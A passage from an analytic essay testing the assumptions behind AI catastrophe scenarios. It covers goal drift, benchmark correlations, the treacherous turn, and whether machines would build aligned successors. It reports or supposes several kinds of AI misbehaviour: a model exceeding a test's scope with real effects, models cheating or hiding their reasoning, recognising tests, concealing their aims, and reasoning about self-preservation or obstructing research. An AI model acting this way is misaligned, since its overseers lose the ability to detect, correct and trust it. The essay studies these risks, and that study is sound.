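| Third | Second or third, with about equal probability |
| Fourth | Third |
| Fifth | Fourth |

The old right-hand end translates into the new right-hand end, so the machine goes where it intuitively should. But if its goal had been to stand in the third of the four places, the new fourth place would score 1 and the new third place about 0.5, and it isn't obvious that this is what the old goal meant. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it is impractical for large models.

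Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes two versions of this problem for people building a machine to make as much diamond as possible. The builders might not know what diamond is ultimately made of, since a carbon atom has six protons and a proton may be made of things nobody has discovered. Or they might know exactly what diamond is but be unable to identify it in the machine's model of the world.

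### Can a crude goal survive unlimited understanding?

In one scenario, a machine acquires a crude goal early and then becomes brilliant. This assumes that the goal survives every change along the way. Omohundro's argument gives the machine a reason to protect its goal but doesn't specify which translation of the goal would count as protecting it, so several outcomes are possible.

A machine's goal can easily survive changes in its model of the world if the goal concerns the machine's own inputs. AIXI's goal survives because its rewards always arrive through the same channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because builders care about the world, and a reward signal is only a stand-in that the machine may try to manipulate. A machine that maximises the number of smiles its camera records could keep that goal through any revolution in physics. It might also feed the camera false images instead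 of doing anything to people's faces, although it could still have reason to stop people from unplugging the camera.

A goal about ordinary objects may survive too. Demski and Garrabrant point out that everything people value exists only in high-level models of the world, and that people keep their values when their theories of physics change. People still wanted chairs after learning about quantum mechanics, for example. Paperclips are as ordinary as chairs, so the paperclip machine would probably still recognise most of them. It would have to decide some odd cases, such as whether a paperclip a few atoms across counts, but people would be in danger whichever way it decided.

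Other goals may turn out to refer to nothing. Conitzer gives the example of people who care about what happens to ghosts. If a machine had only that goal and learned that ghosts don't exist, it might do nothing, or it might pursue whatever in its new model most resembles a ghost. If it had other goals, it might fall back on those. Better understanding could therefore end a crude goal, but it wouldn't ensure that a humane one replaced it.

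So some crude goals can stay fixed while a machine's understanding grows. Anyone proposing a scenario that relies on this should explain what the goal refers to and how the machine carries it over as its model of the world improves. A label such as "happiness", attached to something in an early and confused model, may not refer to the same thing in a much better one. If it comes to refer to happiness as people understand it, the disaster may not happen.

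### Instructing a far superior mind

Suppose builders avoid all these problems and produce a superintelligence that sincerely tries to do what they ask. Conitzer argues that they may still be unable to ask for anything sensible, because the machine will have options that human concepts don't fit. No human can describe an option that humans couldn't think of, so he imagines that ants have aligned humans with the ants' interests, and tells the story through seven short memoirs by these humans.

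In the first memoir, humans spear anteaters and build bridges for the ants. They do both well, but nobody has told them to study disease, and the colonies die of an infection. In the second, humans are free to act as they like and get satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony. They cover much of the land with anteater farms so that they can release the animals and kill them. The ants couldn't have predicted this and couldn't understand it if someone explained.

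In the next three memoirs, the humans face different restrictions. In the first, they may study but may help only in familiar ways, so they identify the deadly fungus and do nothing new about it. In the second, they may only give information. They can tell ants where food is but can't explain infection. In the third, they may take only actions that ants would recognise, so they can lead a sick ant away from the colony but can't develop an antifungal drug.

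Humans have more freedom in the last two. In one, they must leave the anthill as it is, and they fill other planets with laboratories devoted to protecting it. In the other, a council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood as much as humans do, and decides to send some ants into space at close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because an ant that could understand the choice would no longer be much like an ant.

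Unlike ants, people can ask questions and often delegate decisions they don't understand, which weakens the comparison. A patient who knows no surgery can tell a surgeon that being able to walk matters more to her than avoiding a scar. This works because she can understand the possible results, even if she can't follow the operation. Conitzer worries about choices whose results people couldn't understand either. How many such choices there are depends on how much people can understand with help, and he sees no reason to be confident that they can understand everything important. He also thinks that many alignment researchers implicitly have less extreme machines in mind, for which their methods may still be useful.

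In his argument, things can go badly because the request doesn't settle what the machine should do, even if the machine neither misreads nor disregards it. Such a scenario is consistent, but the dopamine drip scenario still isn't. People understand what it is to be drugged against their will, and an obedient machine that understood them would know that they had ruled it out.

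## How far abilities come apart in real systems

Some critics don't believe that a machine could be skilled at manipulating people and ignorant of what they want. Their objection assumes that the two abilities occur together, a factual claim that evidence from real systems can support or undermine.

### Manipulating people and knowing what they want

To manipulate someone, a machine must predict how she would respond to each thing it could say or do, and her response depends on what she believes and wants. The machine should also be able to use this model of her mind to work out what she meant by "happy".

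The argument's doubtful step is from predicting people's responses to modelling their wishes. An online shop can show two versions of a page to a million visitors, keep the one that sells more and repeat, without representing anybody's wishes. But this kind of influence needs many attempts, quick feedback and people who don't resist. A machine at war with humanity would have to deceive particular people in situations that arise only once, such as when a guard has just become suspicious. Trial and error won't work there, so the argument looks sound in the cases that matter most for the scenario.

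A direct test would measure how well many AI systems manipulate people and interpret requests, and look for systems that are good at the first but bad at the second. Broad comparisons of language models provide only indirect evidence, because they rely mostly on tests of science, mathematics and programming.

### A common factor in test scores

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call what the tests share the general factor. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that "general intelligence" in psychology refers to these correlations and not simply to having many abilities. Researchers can look for the same pattern in AI by checking whether models that score well on one test also tend to score well on others.

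Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks (standard tests) rank the models tested on them. The median correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means they rank the models in exactly the same order and 0 means their rankings are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones, so one benchmark's ranking predicts another's almost as well across categories as within them.

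If scores on two tests follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.73, a model two standard deviations above average on one test (roughly the top 2%) has only about a 1.6% chance of being below average on the other, compared with 50% if the abilities were independent. Manipulation and reading intentions may be more or less closely correlated than two typical benchmarks, but if the correlation is similar, few strong manipulators will be poor at reading intentions.

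Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, written after the release of Google's Gemini 3, calculated the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation among models. This sum captured about half of the variance. Every benchmark had a positive weight, and most weights were similar, such as 0.30 for a set of graduate-level science questions, 0.29 for a programming test, and 0.27 for SimpleBench, a set of trick questions about everyday situations. Of the benchmarks with large weights, SimpleBench comes closest to testing common sense, and scores on it rise along with scores in science and programming.

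These correlations probably overstate how closely the abilities are linked. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so scores on two tasks can rise together even if neither ability contributes to the other. Shoe size and vocabulary are correlated among children in the same way, because both increase with age. Epoch AI also filled in missing scores using those of similar models, which may inflate the correlations.

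The choice of tests also affects how many separate abilities a study finds. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, one 2023 study of language models found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while another from the same year found only one. Tests that don't measure persuasion can't show whether it is a separate ability.

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

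The analysis also found a second, much weaker pattern, which is slight evidence for the contingent world. Some models were good at acting as agents but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The pattern is called "Claudiness" because most of these were Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and its models didn't become exceptional at mathematics without a similar investment in it.

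If manipulating people and understanding what they want are inherently linked, an AI that manipulates people expertly but has no idea what they want would be very surprising. If the two abilities go together only because developers work on both, such an AI could exist if developers neglected understanding. But customers pay for assistants that understand requests, so developers are less likely to neglect this ability than almost any other.

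### Strong systems with uneven profiles

Even if abilities were perfectly correlated across models, a model wouldn't necessarily be equally good at all of them by human standards. For example, each new robot could be better than the last at both multiplication and folding shirts, while every robot still multiplied faster than any human and folded shirts worse than a ten-year-old.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 98% in September 2026 on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, according to the company's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives the model 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Both gaps are small on a scale where GPT-5 scores 150 and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130.

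The gaps are much larger in how models behave when they don't know something. The testing company Artificial Analysis asks models difficult factual questions and reports a hallucination rate, which *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and refusals. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines the other 30 has a rate of 10/40, or 25%.

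Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra. Only one model had a higher overall score. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives October rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 50% for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

A comparison from September, on an earlier version of the test, is even more informative because the two models had the same overall score of 53. From the percentages in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), we can work out what each did with 100 questions:

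| Response | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 63 | 50 |
| Wrong | 19 | 8 |
| Partial answer or no answer | 18 | 42 |

GPT-6 Astra answered more questions correctly, but Argon was much more likely to abstain when it didn't have the answer. No one could have predicted this difference from their overall scores alone. Greater ability also doesn't reliably reduce guessing. Google's stronger Gemini 4 Carbon answered ten percentage points more of the October questions correctly than Argon did, but its hallucination rate was 11%.

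A high rate could mean that a model can't tell what it knows from what it doesn't, or that it can tell and answers anyway. Artificial Analysis (2025) blames tests that reward correct answers without penalising wrong ones, which give developers and their models a reason to attempt every question. If training has taught models to answer even when they can tell they are guessing, part of the gap is a difference in habits and is weak evidence of how far their abilities diverge.

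The hallucination rate also depends heavily on the test. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch page gave GPT-6 Astra a rate of 4.2% on a different measure, and that the company soon changed the figure to 2%. The earlier results still show that two systems of similar overall strength can differ several-fold on a trait that matters a great deal to anyone relying on them, though those results don't mean that GPT-6 Astra makes things up half the time in ordinary use.

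### Mitchell's objection

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) objected that the machines in two classic risk scenarios are supposed to be superintelligent "without any basic humanlike common sense". One is Bostrom's paperclip machine, and the other is Russell's example of a climate-control system that restores carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels by eliminating the human population. Mitchell argued that research on how people think suggests human intelligence is "a strongly integrated system" in which emotions, desires, a sense of self and common sense are closely connected, and that it isn't clear they can be separated.

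Mitchell's evidence comes from humans and may not apply to machines. Elsewhere in the same paper, she explains that things people do without effort, such as holding a conversation, had proved much harder for computers than chess or Go. So machines already had some abilities without others that accompany them in humans. She could reply that this was true only of narrow machines, and that a general intelligence would have to be integrated. That is a reasonable conjecture, but it doesn't specify which parts would have to be integrated with which.

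Some of what she wrote about the limits of AI is now out of date. In 2021 she could say that nobody knew how to give machines common sense, and that charades, which requires working out what other people are thinking, was far beyond them. Current language models have a great deal of everyday knowledge, and the best ones can handle situations they haven't seen before.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar game-like environments when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between steps. On 96% of levels, it needed fewer actions than the median person tested.

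This progress supports one part of Mitchell's objection. The systems closest to general intelligence do have common sense, as she said they would need to, and it would be strange to expect a superintelligence to have less of it than GPT-6 Astra. But these systems acquired it mainly from text, without a human body or upbringing, which counts against her view that common sense is inseparable from the rest of human psychology.

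Mitchell's objection also depends on common sense affecting what a machine pursues. She describes common sense as knowledge of the world together with the ability to use it to make predictions and guide actions. Russell's climate machine could have all of that and use it to anticipate resistance. Her objection rules out such a machine only if common sense is connected to humane desires in machines as well as in people. Some language models cheat despite instructions not to, which suggests that the connection can at least be loose.

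### Steady pursuit or a hot mess

Another pair of assumptions is that a machine is highly capable and that it steadily pursues one goal. The paperclip machine, for example, does nothing but make paperclips for centuries. A machine that made random mistakes would be dangerous in a different way, more like a badly run chemical plant than an enemy.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested which kind of failure is more common by giving models the same task many times, usually at least 30. They divided the error into bias, which is consistent, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next:

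error = bias² + variance

Suppose a kitchen scale weighs a 100-gram block repeatedly, and its readings average 104 grams with a variance of 9. The squared bias is 4² = 16, so the mean squared error is 16 + 9 = 25, and variance accounts for 9/25, or 36%, of it. Hägele and colleagues call this share error-incoherence. A value of 0 means a model fails the same way every time, and 1 means its failures follow no consistent direction.

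The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks, and questions about safety. The incoherent share grew as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. This was partly because hard questions take longer, but a model's longer attempts at the same question were also more incoherent than its shorter ones, although about as accurate.

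Larger models' errors weren't consistently more coherent. Within the Qwen3 family, errors on easy questions became more coherent as the models grew, while errors on the hardest questions became less coherent or stayed about the same. In a separate experiment, networks of different sizes were trained to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Increasing the size reduced bias faster than variance, so the networks improved faster at identifying the target than at reaching it reliably.

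The incoherent share of error can rise even as models become less erratic. If a small model has a total error of 20, of which 5 is variance, and a large model has a total error of 4, of which 3 is variance, the share rises from 25% to 75%. The large model is still steadier and much closer to the target.

Models can reduce variance as well. When Hägele and colleagues averaged groups of answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the group's size, so averaging 32 answers cut it to about a thirty-second. They point out that an agent usually can't average its actions in the world, because it can't undo them. But it could compare many draft plans before acting on one.

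The researchers believed that their tasks rewarded what people actually wanted, so a model that learned its training objective perfectly would have had no bias left. As they acknowledge, this is the main limit on what the study shows about the classic scenarios. In the smile-counting story, the objective itself is wrong. As that machine improves, its variance falls and it gets closer to maximising smiles, but the difference between smiles and happiness remains as bias. Hägele and colleagues worry that this kind of bias would come to dominate the errors of capable models with badly specified objectives.

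Hacker-Opus fits that concern because its attacks on outside systems were systematic within a task, though it showed no sign of a longer-term goal. The evidence from 2025 models on properly rewarded tasks therefore makes it less likely that ordinary training would produce the patient, single-minded machine by accident, but it has much less bearing on a machine whose training consistently rewarded the wrong thing.

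### Weaknesses that a winner could afford

Real systems can be outstanding at mathematics yet guess often, and skilled at short tasks yet inconsistent on long ones. Some also identify what a user wants and then do something else. But none of these results shows a system that is good at manipulating people and bad at understanding what they ask for, and the correlations suggest that such a system would be rare.

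Whether a machine able to defeat all opposition could still have a gap in its abilities depends on whether its opponents could exploit that gap. If the machine guessed when it didn't know something, they could hide a few crucial facts and let it act on its guesses. If it misjudged what people wanted, they could offer false surrenders it couldn't recognise. A machine with either weakness might still do terrible damage, but it would be unlikely to keep winning against opponents who were looking for weaknesses.

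A machine that is weak in one area might also get help from another model. GPT-6 Astra could in principle pass its uncertain answers to Argon for checking, and a machine that was poor at reading people could consult a model that was good at it. A scenario in which a single model's blind spot persists needs a reason why the machine never sought this help, even though it would lose without it.

Some weaknesses don't give a machine's opponents an advantage. A machine that can't fold shirts can pay someone to do it. A machine that is indifferent to people might lose some allies if they found out, but its indifference wouldn't make its predictions worse.

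A machine can also win despite an exploitable weakness if the contest ends before anyone can exploit it. In Conitzer's example, an AI suddenly releases a deadly organism, though it understands much of the world less well than people do. Such a machine wins with one overwhelming ability and can be incompetent at nearly everything else, including working out what people want. But it wins by surprising humanity rather than outwitting it, and the machine in the happiness story is usually described as able to do both.

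## Do the abilities arrive in the order the story needs?

Before a machine became able to defeat humanity, there would be a period when its makers could notice a problem and switch it off. A scenario therefore works only if the machine acquires its abilities in an order that lets it avoid being switched off during that period. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, criticizes a "notable lack of concrete, step-by-step processes" leading from AI's present abilities to catastrophe.

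The classic stories make two assumptions about the order in which abilities arrive. One is that the machine learns to hide its aims before it does anything that reveals them. The other is that it can pass its aims on to a more capable successor, although its makers failed to pass theirs on to it.

### Hiding before slipping

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called the first pattern the "treacherous turn". A weak AI with unwelcome aims behaves well, because otherwise people would switch it off or retrain it. Its behaviour may improve as it grows more intelligent, because it gets better at working out what its makers want to see. Once nobody can stop it, it acts on the aims it had all along. An example is the smile machine, which puts on concerts while its makers are watching and would paralyse faces if they weren't.

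To hide its aims from its makers, a machine must know that they would object, realise that they could do something about it, and be able to keep up the pretence. It needs all three abilities before it first does something that would reveal those aims. Children don't acquire these abilities all at once. A two-year-old who wants a biscuit takes it in front of his mother, while a four-year-old waits until she has left the room and then denies taking it.

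The opposite thesis, the "sordid stumble", is that a machine with undesirable aims will reveal them before it is good enough at deception to hide them. People associate it with the AI developer Ben Goertzel, who replied to Bostrom's book in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015). In 2017 Seth Baum, Anthony Barrett and Yampolskiy modelled the disagreement between Bostrom and Goertzel, and one of the three disputed points in their model was how well people can evaluate an AI's values.

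Neither thesis contradicts itself. They differ over how long the clumsy period lasts and how much people would see during it. A widely used model has many chances to give itself away. If it holds two million conversations a day and slips in one in every ten million, it will slip about six times a month. But somebody would still have to find those six slips among 60 million conversations and recognise that they weren't ordinary errors.

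Language models may never go through the two-year-old's stage. Pre-training exposes them to text about lying, testing and being switched off, probably before they have any long-term goals. Wheaton finds this order reassuring, but if a bad goal does form in such a model, the model will already have learned how people would react.

A defender of such a scenario can't explain the crudeness of the machine's goal with an early start and its secrecy with a late one. If the machine acquires its goal early, it has to hide the goal while it is still clumsy. If it acquires the goal late, hiding is easier, but the crudeness is harder to explain.

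### Stumbles in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, partly because the models' abilities were limited. By summer 2026, more capable models were misbehaving in ways that affected outsiders.

In one test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. A machine waiting for a safer time to act would have avoided this behaviour, because it led to a public report while its makers could still retrain it. The behaviour doesn't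 show that the model had a hidden long-term aim.

This fits the sordid stumble, but a stumble protects people only if they notice it, interpret it correctly and act on it. People were slow to learn about some of the incidents. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) says that OpenAI's agents began their behaviour in May, that OpenAI disclosed it only at the end of July, and that outsiders learned in August that matters were worse than OpenAI had implied.

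Interpretation was also a problem. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that Anthropic told Congress that incidents involving Claude were the result of a misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", a statement it later walked back. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled this better.

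However, Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing down reinforcement learning to improve safety after the incidents. Someone who believes in the sordid stumble would hope for roughly this response.

It is harder to establish whether such responses remove the cause. Models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the newer models were more aware of being tested. METR (2026) had warned in March, in its review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, that such awareness might weaken the results of alignment tests. A treacherous machine would need to recognise tests, but a model can recognise them without having a hidden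 aim.

In October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models posed little risk of catastrophe through misalignment as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought this was probably right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company had the right to veto the review, although it redacted nothing.

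The judgment is reassuring about those models, but it is little evidence about which of the two theses is right. A model too weak to do catastrophic harm hasn't reached the point at which a treacherous turn would happen. Reassurance based on weakness also stops applying as models improve. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger covert abilities than the company believes, and that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale. The report also argues from experience with earlier models, an inference that would fail if a treacherous turn occurred.

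### Can good behaviour count as evidence?

If a dangerous machine would behave exactly like a safe one, it's hard to see what observation could count as evidence that a given machine is safe. In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, Danaher compares this with a position in the philosophy of religion. Sceptical theists hold that people can't expect to understand God's reasons, so suffering that looks pointless is no evidence that God doesn't exist. Their critics reply that if appearances are so unreliable, people can't trust their own judgment about much else, such as whether to prevent the suffering.

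Danaher argued that Bostrom reasons similarly about machines that look safe, and that this reasoning might have similarly damaging effects. He thought this could be a reason to reject the doomsayers' position or another reason to accept it. He also wanted people in the debate to agree on a standard of proof, since showing that a deception is possible is much easier than showing that it is likely.

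Danaher's comparison is about whether anyone could test the scenario, and an untestable claim may still be consistent or even true. But the comparison is only partly right about machines, because good behaviour is some evidence of safety unless every dangerous machine can fake it.

Suppose one AI in ten has a dangerous aim. A safe AI passes a test 99% of the time, and so does a dangerous AI that can hide its aim. A dangerous AI that can't hide it passes 20% of the time.

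| Share of dangerous AIs able to hide | Chance that an AI that passes is dangerous |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2% |
| Half | 6.3% |
| All | 10% |

A pass cuts the danger by more than three quarters in the first row but leaves it unchanged in the last. Unlike the God of the sceptical theists, a machine might go through an early period of being bad at concealment, and tests during that period would be informative. They wouldn't settle the matter, because later training could change the machine's aims.

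The weakest consistent version of the assumption involves no concealment. A young smile machine that can't alter people's faces will try to cheer them up, since that is its best way to get smiles. It tells no lies and passes its tests. Its behaviour changes only when it gains new options, as with Yudkowsky's young machine that couldn't yet make molecular smileys. This version makes the scenario less certain, because the makers of a machine with nothing to hide could ask what it would do with more power, or give it that power in a simulation. The scenario therefore needs makers who didn't try or tests that missed the problem.

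In another version, the machines do make mistakes. People correct the faults they can see, and after several generations of models the remaining faults are the ones that are hardest to see. This is plausible, because some models that trainers penalised for suspicious reasoning have already learned to hide it. But the scenario becomes slower and less surprising, since it takes several generations and the early faults serve as warnings. It ends early if people treat one of those warnings as a reason to stop.

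### Would a machine want a better version of itself?

The second assumption concerns self-improvement. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives the usual view that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any goal. But Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that nobody knows how to give a more capable machine the goal they want. A machine building a more capable one would seem to have the same problem.

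In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024), a law professor, accepts the standard case for AI risk and applies it to the AI itself. If a highly capable system with a different goal threatens people, Salib argues, it threatens a less capable AI for the same reasons. An AI that understood this would decline to improve itself until it could do so safely.

He imagines a machine that engineers rewarded for making paperclips. It earned its rewards by bending metal, so it came to value bending rather than paperclips themselves. It then trains a more capable successor with the same reward. The successor discovers that casting paperclips is faster and comes to value casting. It makes more paperclips than the first machine did, but the first machine values bending, and it now has a stronger rival for the world's metal.

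The bender could easily copy the code that calculates the reward, because that code is readable. But its actual values are spread over billions of numbers inside a neural network, and it can't copy them into a different network unless it can interpret those numbers. This is a problem for any scenario in which a machine both hides its goal and passes it on, because if nobody can read a network's goals, the first is easier but the second is harder. A machine that does both has to be much better than its makers at interpreting networks.

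Salib also considers two less drastic kinds of improvement. The bender could make exact copies of itself with identical goals. But if its goal is to maximise the metal that it bends *itself*, each copy would try to maximise its own bending and become a competitor. He expects such goals to be common, because training usually rewards a system for what it does, not for what happens in the world at large. The bender could also run the same network on faster hardware. He thinks that might require something like building a semiconductor factory, which people could notice, and that a mind running at a very different speed might develop different priorities.

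His answer about hardware is the least convincing. A machine could rent computers instead of building a factory, and it could run the same network faster without altering it. A thousandfold increase in speed might be enough of an advantage for some scenarios even if the machine became no wiser.

### Six possible orders

What a machine does, Salib argues, depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities. It may learn to improve AI, to recognise that an improved AI could threaten it, and to align an improved AI with its own goals. There are six possible orders, and he makes a first estimate of how dangerous each would be for people:

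| Order | What the machine does | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, recognise, align | Improves itself until it sees the risk, then waits until it can align | Moderate |
| Improve, align, recognise | Improves itself without stopping | High |
| Recognise, improve, align | Waits until it can align | Low |
| Recognise, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Align, recognise, improve | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |
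| Align, improve, recognise | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |

Salib considers "recognise, improve, align" by far the most likely order. Most people can follow the argument that a powerful AI might turn on its makers, and *Terminator 2* is enough to explain it. Only a few people can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. Solving alignment also requires understanding what could go wrong, and alignment research would probably turn up many ways to build capable but unaligned machines before it found a solution.

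He then argues that most of the dangerous orders would be good news if they were likely. People can already improve AI, so if alignment were easier than that, they should expect to solve it soon. If alignment tended to arrive before anyone recognised the risk, it would have to happen almost by itself.

This reasoning assumes that what is hard for people is also hard for machines. Current AI systems give some reason to doubt this, since they are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others that look easier. A machine might easily align a successor with its own goal and still be unable to help people align AI with theirs, because its method might depend on access to its own workings or on its goal being simple.

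So far, though, the abilities have arrived in the order Salib expected. He noted in 2024 that GPT-4 could explain the risk but didn't seem very good at machine-learning research. Models have since become much better at such research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July 2026 models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Calvin's list, which Mowshowitz reproduces, gives 26% as the share of AI development tasks that Claude "leads".

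Salib also predicted that progress would level off at roughly human ability, at least if the AIs could control it. Current models show little sign of holding back progress, since they do a great deal of AI development work when people ask them to. This is weak evidence against his argument, which applies only to AIs with long-term goals to protect, and even Hacker-Opus showed no sign of having such a goal. Still, a model can explain why its successor might not share its goals and then help train that successor.

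### Reasons to take the gamble

A machine trying to protect its goal could get around Salib's argument in several ways, most obviously by solving the alignment problem. It could run experiments on copies of itself, and might be a better researcher than any human. But if its makers were using the same machine for their own alignment research, it would have to hide the solution from them, so the scenario would again depend on concealment.

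The machine could also change itself in small steps and check after each one that it still had the same goal. Salib replies that altering oneself carries the same risk as building a successor, because once the goal has drifted, the altered machine will keep its new goal rather than change back. The machine could try to predict a drift just before it happened, but he doubts this would work unless it could already interpret its own network.

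However, an AI may accept some drift in its successor's goals. Suppose an AI that values bending metal can bend 1,000 tonnes by itself. Its successor would control a billion tonnes, casting 99% and bending the other 1%, or 10 million tonnes. The first AI gets far more bent metal by building the successor, even though the successor mostly prefers casting. If the successor didn't value bending at all, the first AI would do better to bend the metal itself.

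A machine may also gamble on building a successor because waiting is dangerous. Salib points out that people tend to stop running old models when they develop better ones. He treats this as a reason for an AI to obstruct their research, but it could equally be a reason to build a successor sooner. Suppose the machine has a 2% chance of achieving its goal if it does nothing, because its makers will soon replace it. If it builds a successor, there is a 10% chance that the successor will share its goal, and a successor that does has a 90% chance of achieving it. Building the successor raises the chance of success to 9% (0.1 × 0.9), so the machine builds it. If it had a 30% chance without a successor, it would wait.

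Rivals could create the same pressure. Salib thinks AIs might resist it better than people do, because they could show one another their code or reason that an exact copy will choose as they do, and because there might be very few of them at first. He adds that such a race may not be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by building a successor no matter what the other does. If each AI would prefer that nobody build one, they can all hold back as long as each trusts the others to do so.

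People would probably carry on improving AI anyway. Salib suggests that the AIs might secretly disrupt this research, which he thinks could protect people from its consequences. But companies look for such behaviour as a sign of misalignment, so an AI that did it clumsily would alert them.

### Trusting an equal

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a more abstract obstacle, which remains even if a machine can read its own goal perfectly. They considered an agent that takes an action only if it can prove, from a fixed set of axioms, that the action serves its goal. The agent is trying to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms.

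The agent can't check the successor's actions one at a time, because it builds the successor to find actions the agent hasn't thought of. The agent needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves is true. Since the two share the same axioms, the agent would have to prove that anything provable from its own axioms is true.

A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 limits the guarantee. Any consistent system of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove "if this statement is provable in the system, then it is true" only for statements it can already prove. The guarantee would therefore cover only actions that the agent could already approve for itself, and it didn't need a successor for those.

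The agent can trust a successor that reasons from weaker axioms, because it can prove from its own axioms that the weaker ones are reliable. But that successor can trust only a successor with still weaker axioms. Each generation can prove less than the one before, which is the opposite of what self-improvement is supposed to achieve. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle but thought these only partly addressed the underlying puzzle.

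The obstacle applies only to agents that require proof. A surgeon who hands a difficult operation to a gifted younger colleague relies on years of watching her work. A machine that accepted this kind of evidence could build a successor as capable as itself or more so, at some risk of being wrong. But if each of 20 successors has a 95% chance of inheriting the goal from the one before, the goal has about a 36% chance of reaching the last.

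People could still be in danger if the goal didn't survive. If a machine that values bending metal is replaced by one that values casting it, people who live on top of the ore are no safer. So the weakest consistent version of the assumption is that each generation of machines is more capable than the last and that none of them gives people enough weight. Some machines might be careless about preserving their goals, or might risk building a successor with different goals because they expect to be replaced anyway. People might also make the improvements themselves, with or without the machines' help.

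In this version the outcome is less certain, because nobody can predict what goals the last machine in the series will have, and the drift might even lead to a better result. Progress is probably slower as well. A machine that is trying to preserve its goal has to stop and test each successor, and a machine that depends on people to train the next model has to wait for them. To go from human ability to overwhelming superiority in a few days by redesigning itself, a machine must either skip these checks or have already solved the problem its makers could not.

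## What scenarios assume about builders, rivals and defenders

A story about a dangerous machine also assumes that people will build it and give it power, that rivals will fail to match it, and that everyone else will fail to stop it. Besides complaining that the machine misunderstands its instructions, Pinker objected to the builders in these stories. He wrote that the stories need people who are gifted enough to design an all-powerful machine but "so idiotic" that they put it in charge of everything before they have tested it.

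Pinker expects engineers to develop AI as they develop other technology, in small steps, testing it before release and constantly adjusting it afterwards. Death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% from their peaks, and he credits governments and engineers who learned from accident statistics.

Builders can be both brilliant and careless. In 1986, engineers who understood the space shuttle Challenger's seals advised against launching it in cold weather, and managers launched it anyway. People do usually test powerful machines, which supports Pinker's view, but engineers can learn from accidents only if the accidents are survivable and reveal the fault. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a reply to Yudkowsky, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2022) pointed out that companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving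 alignment. Ordinary failures may therefore not force them to solve it until it is too late.

### How careful people could hand over control

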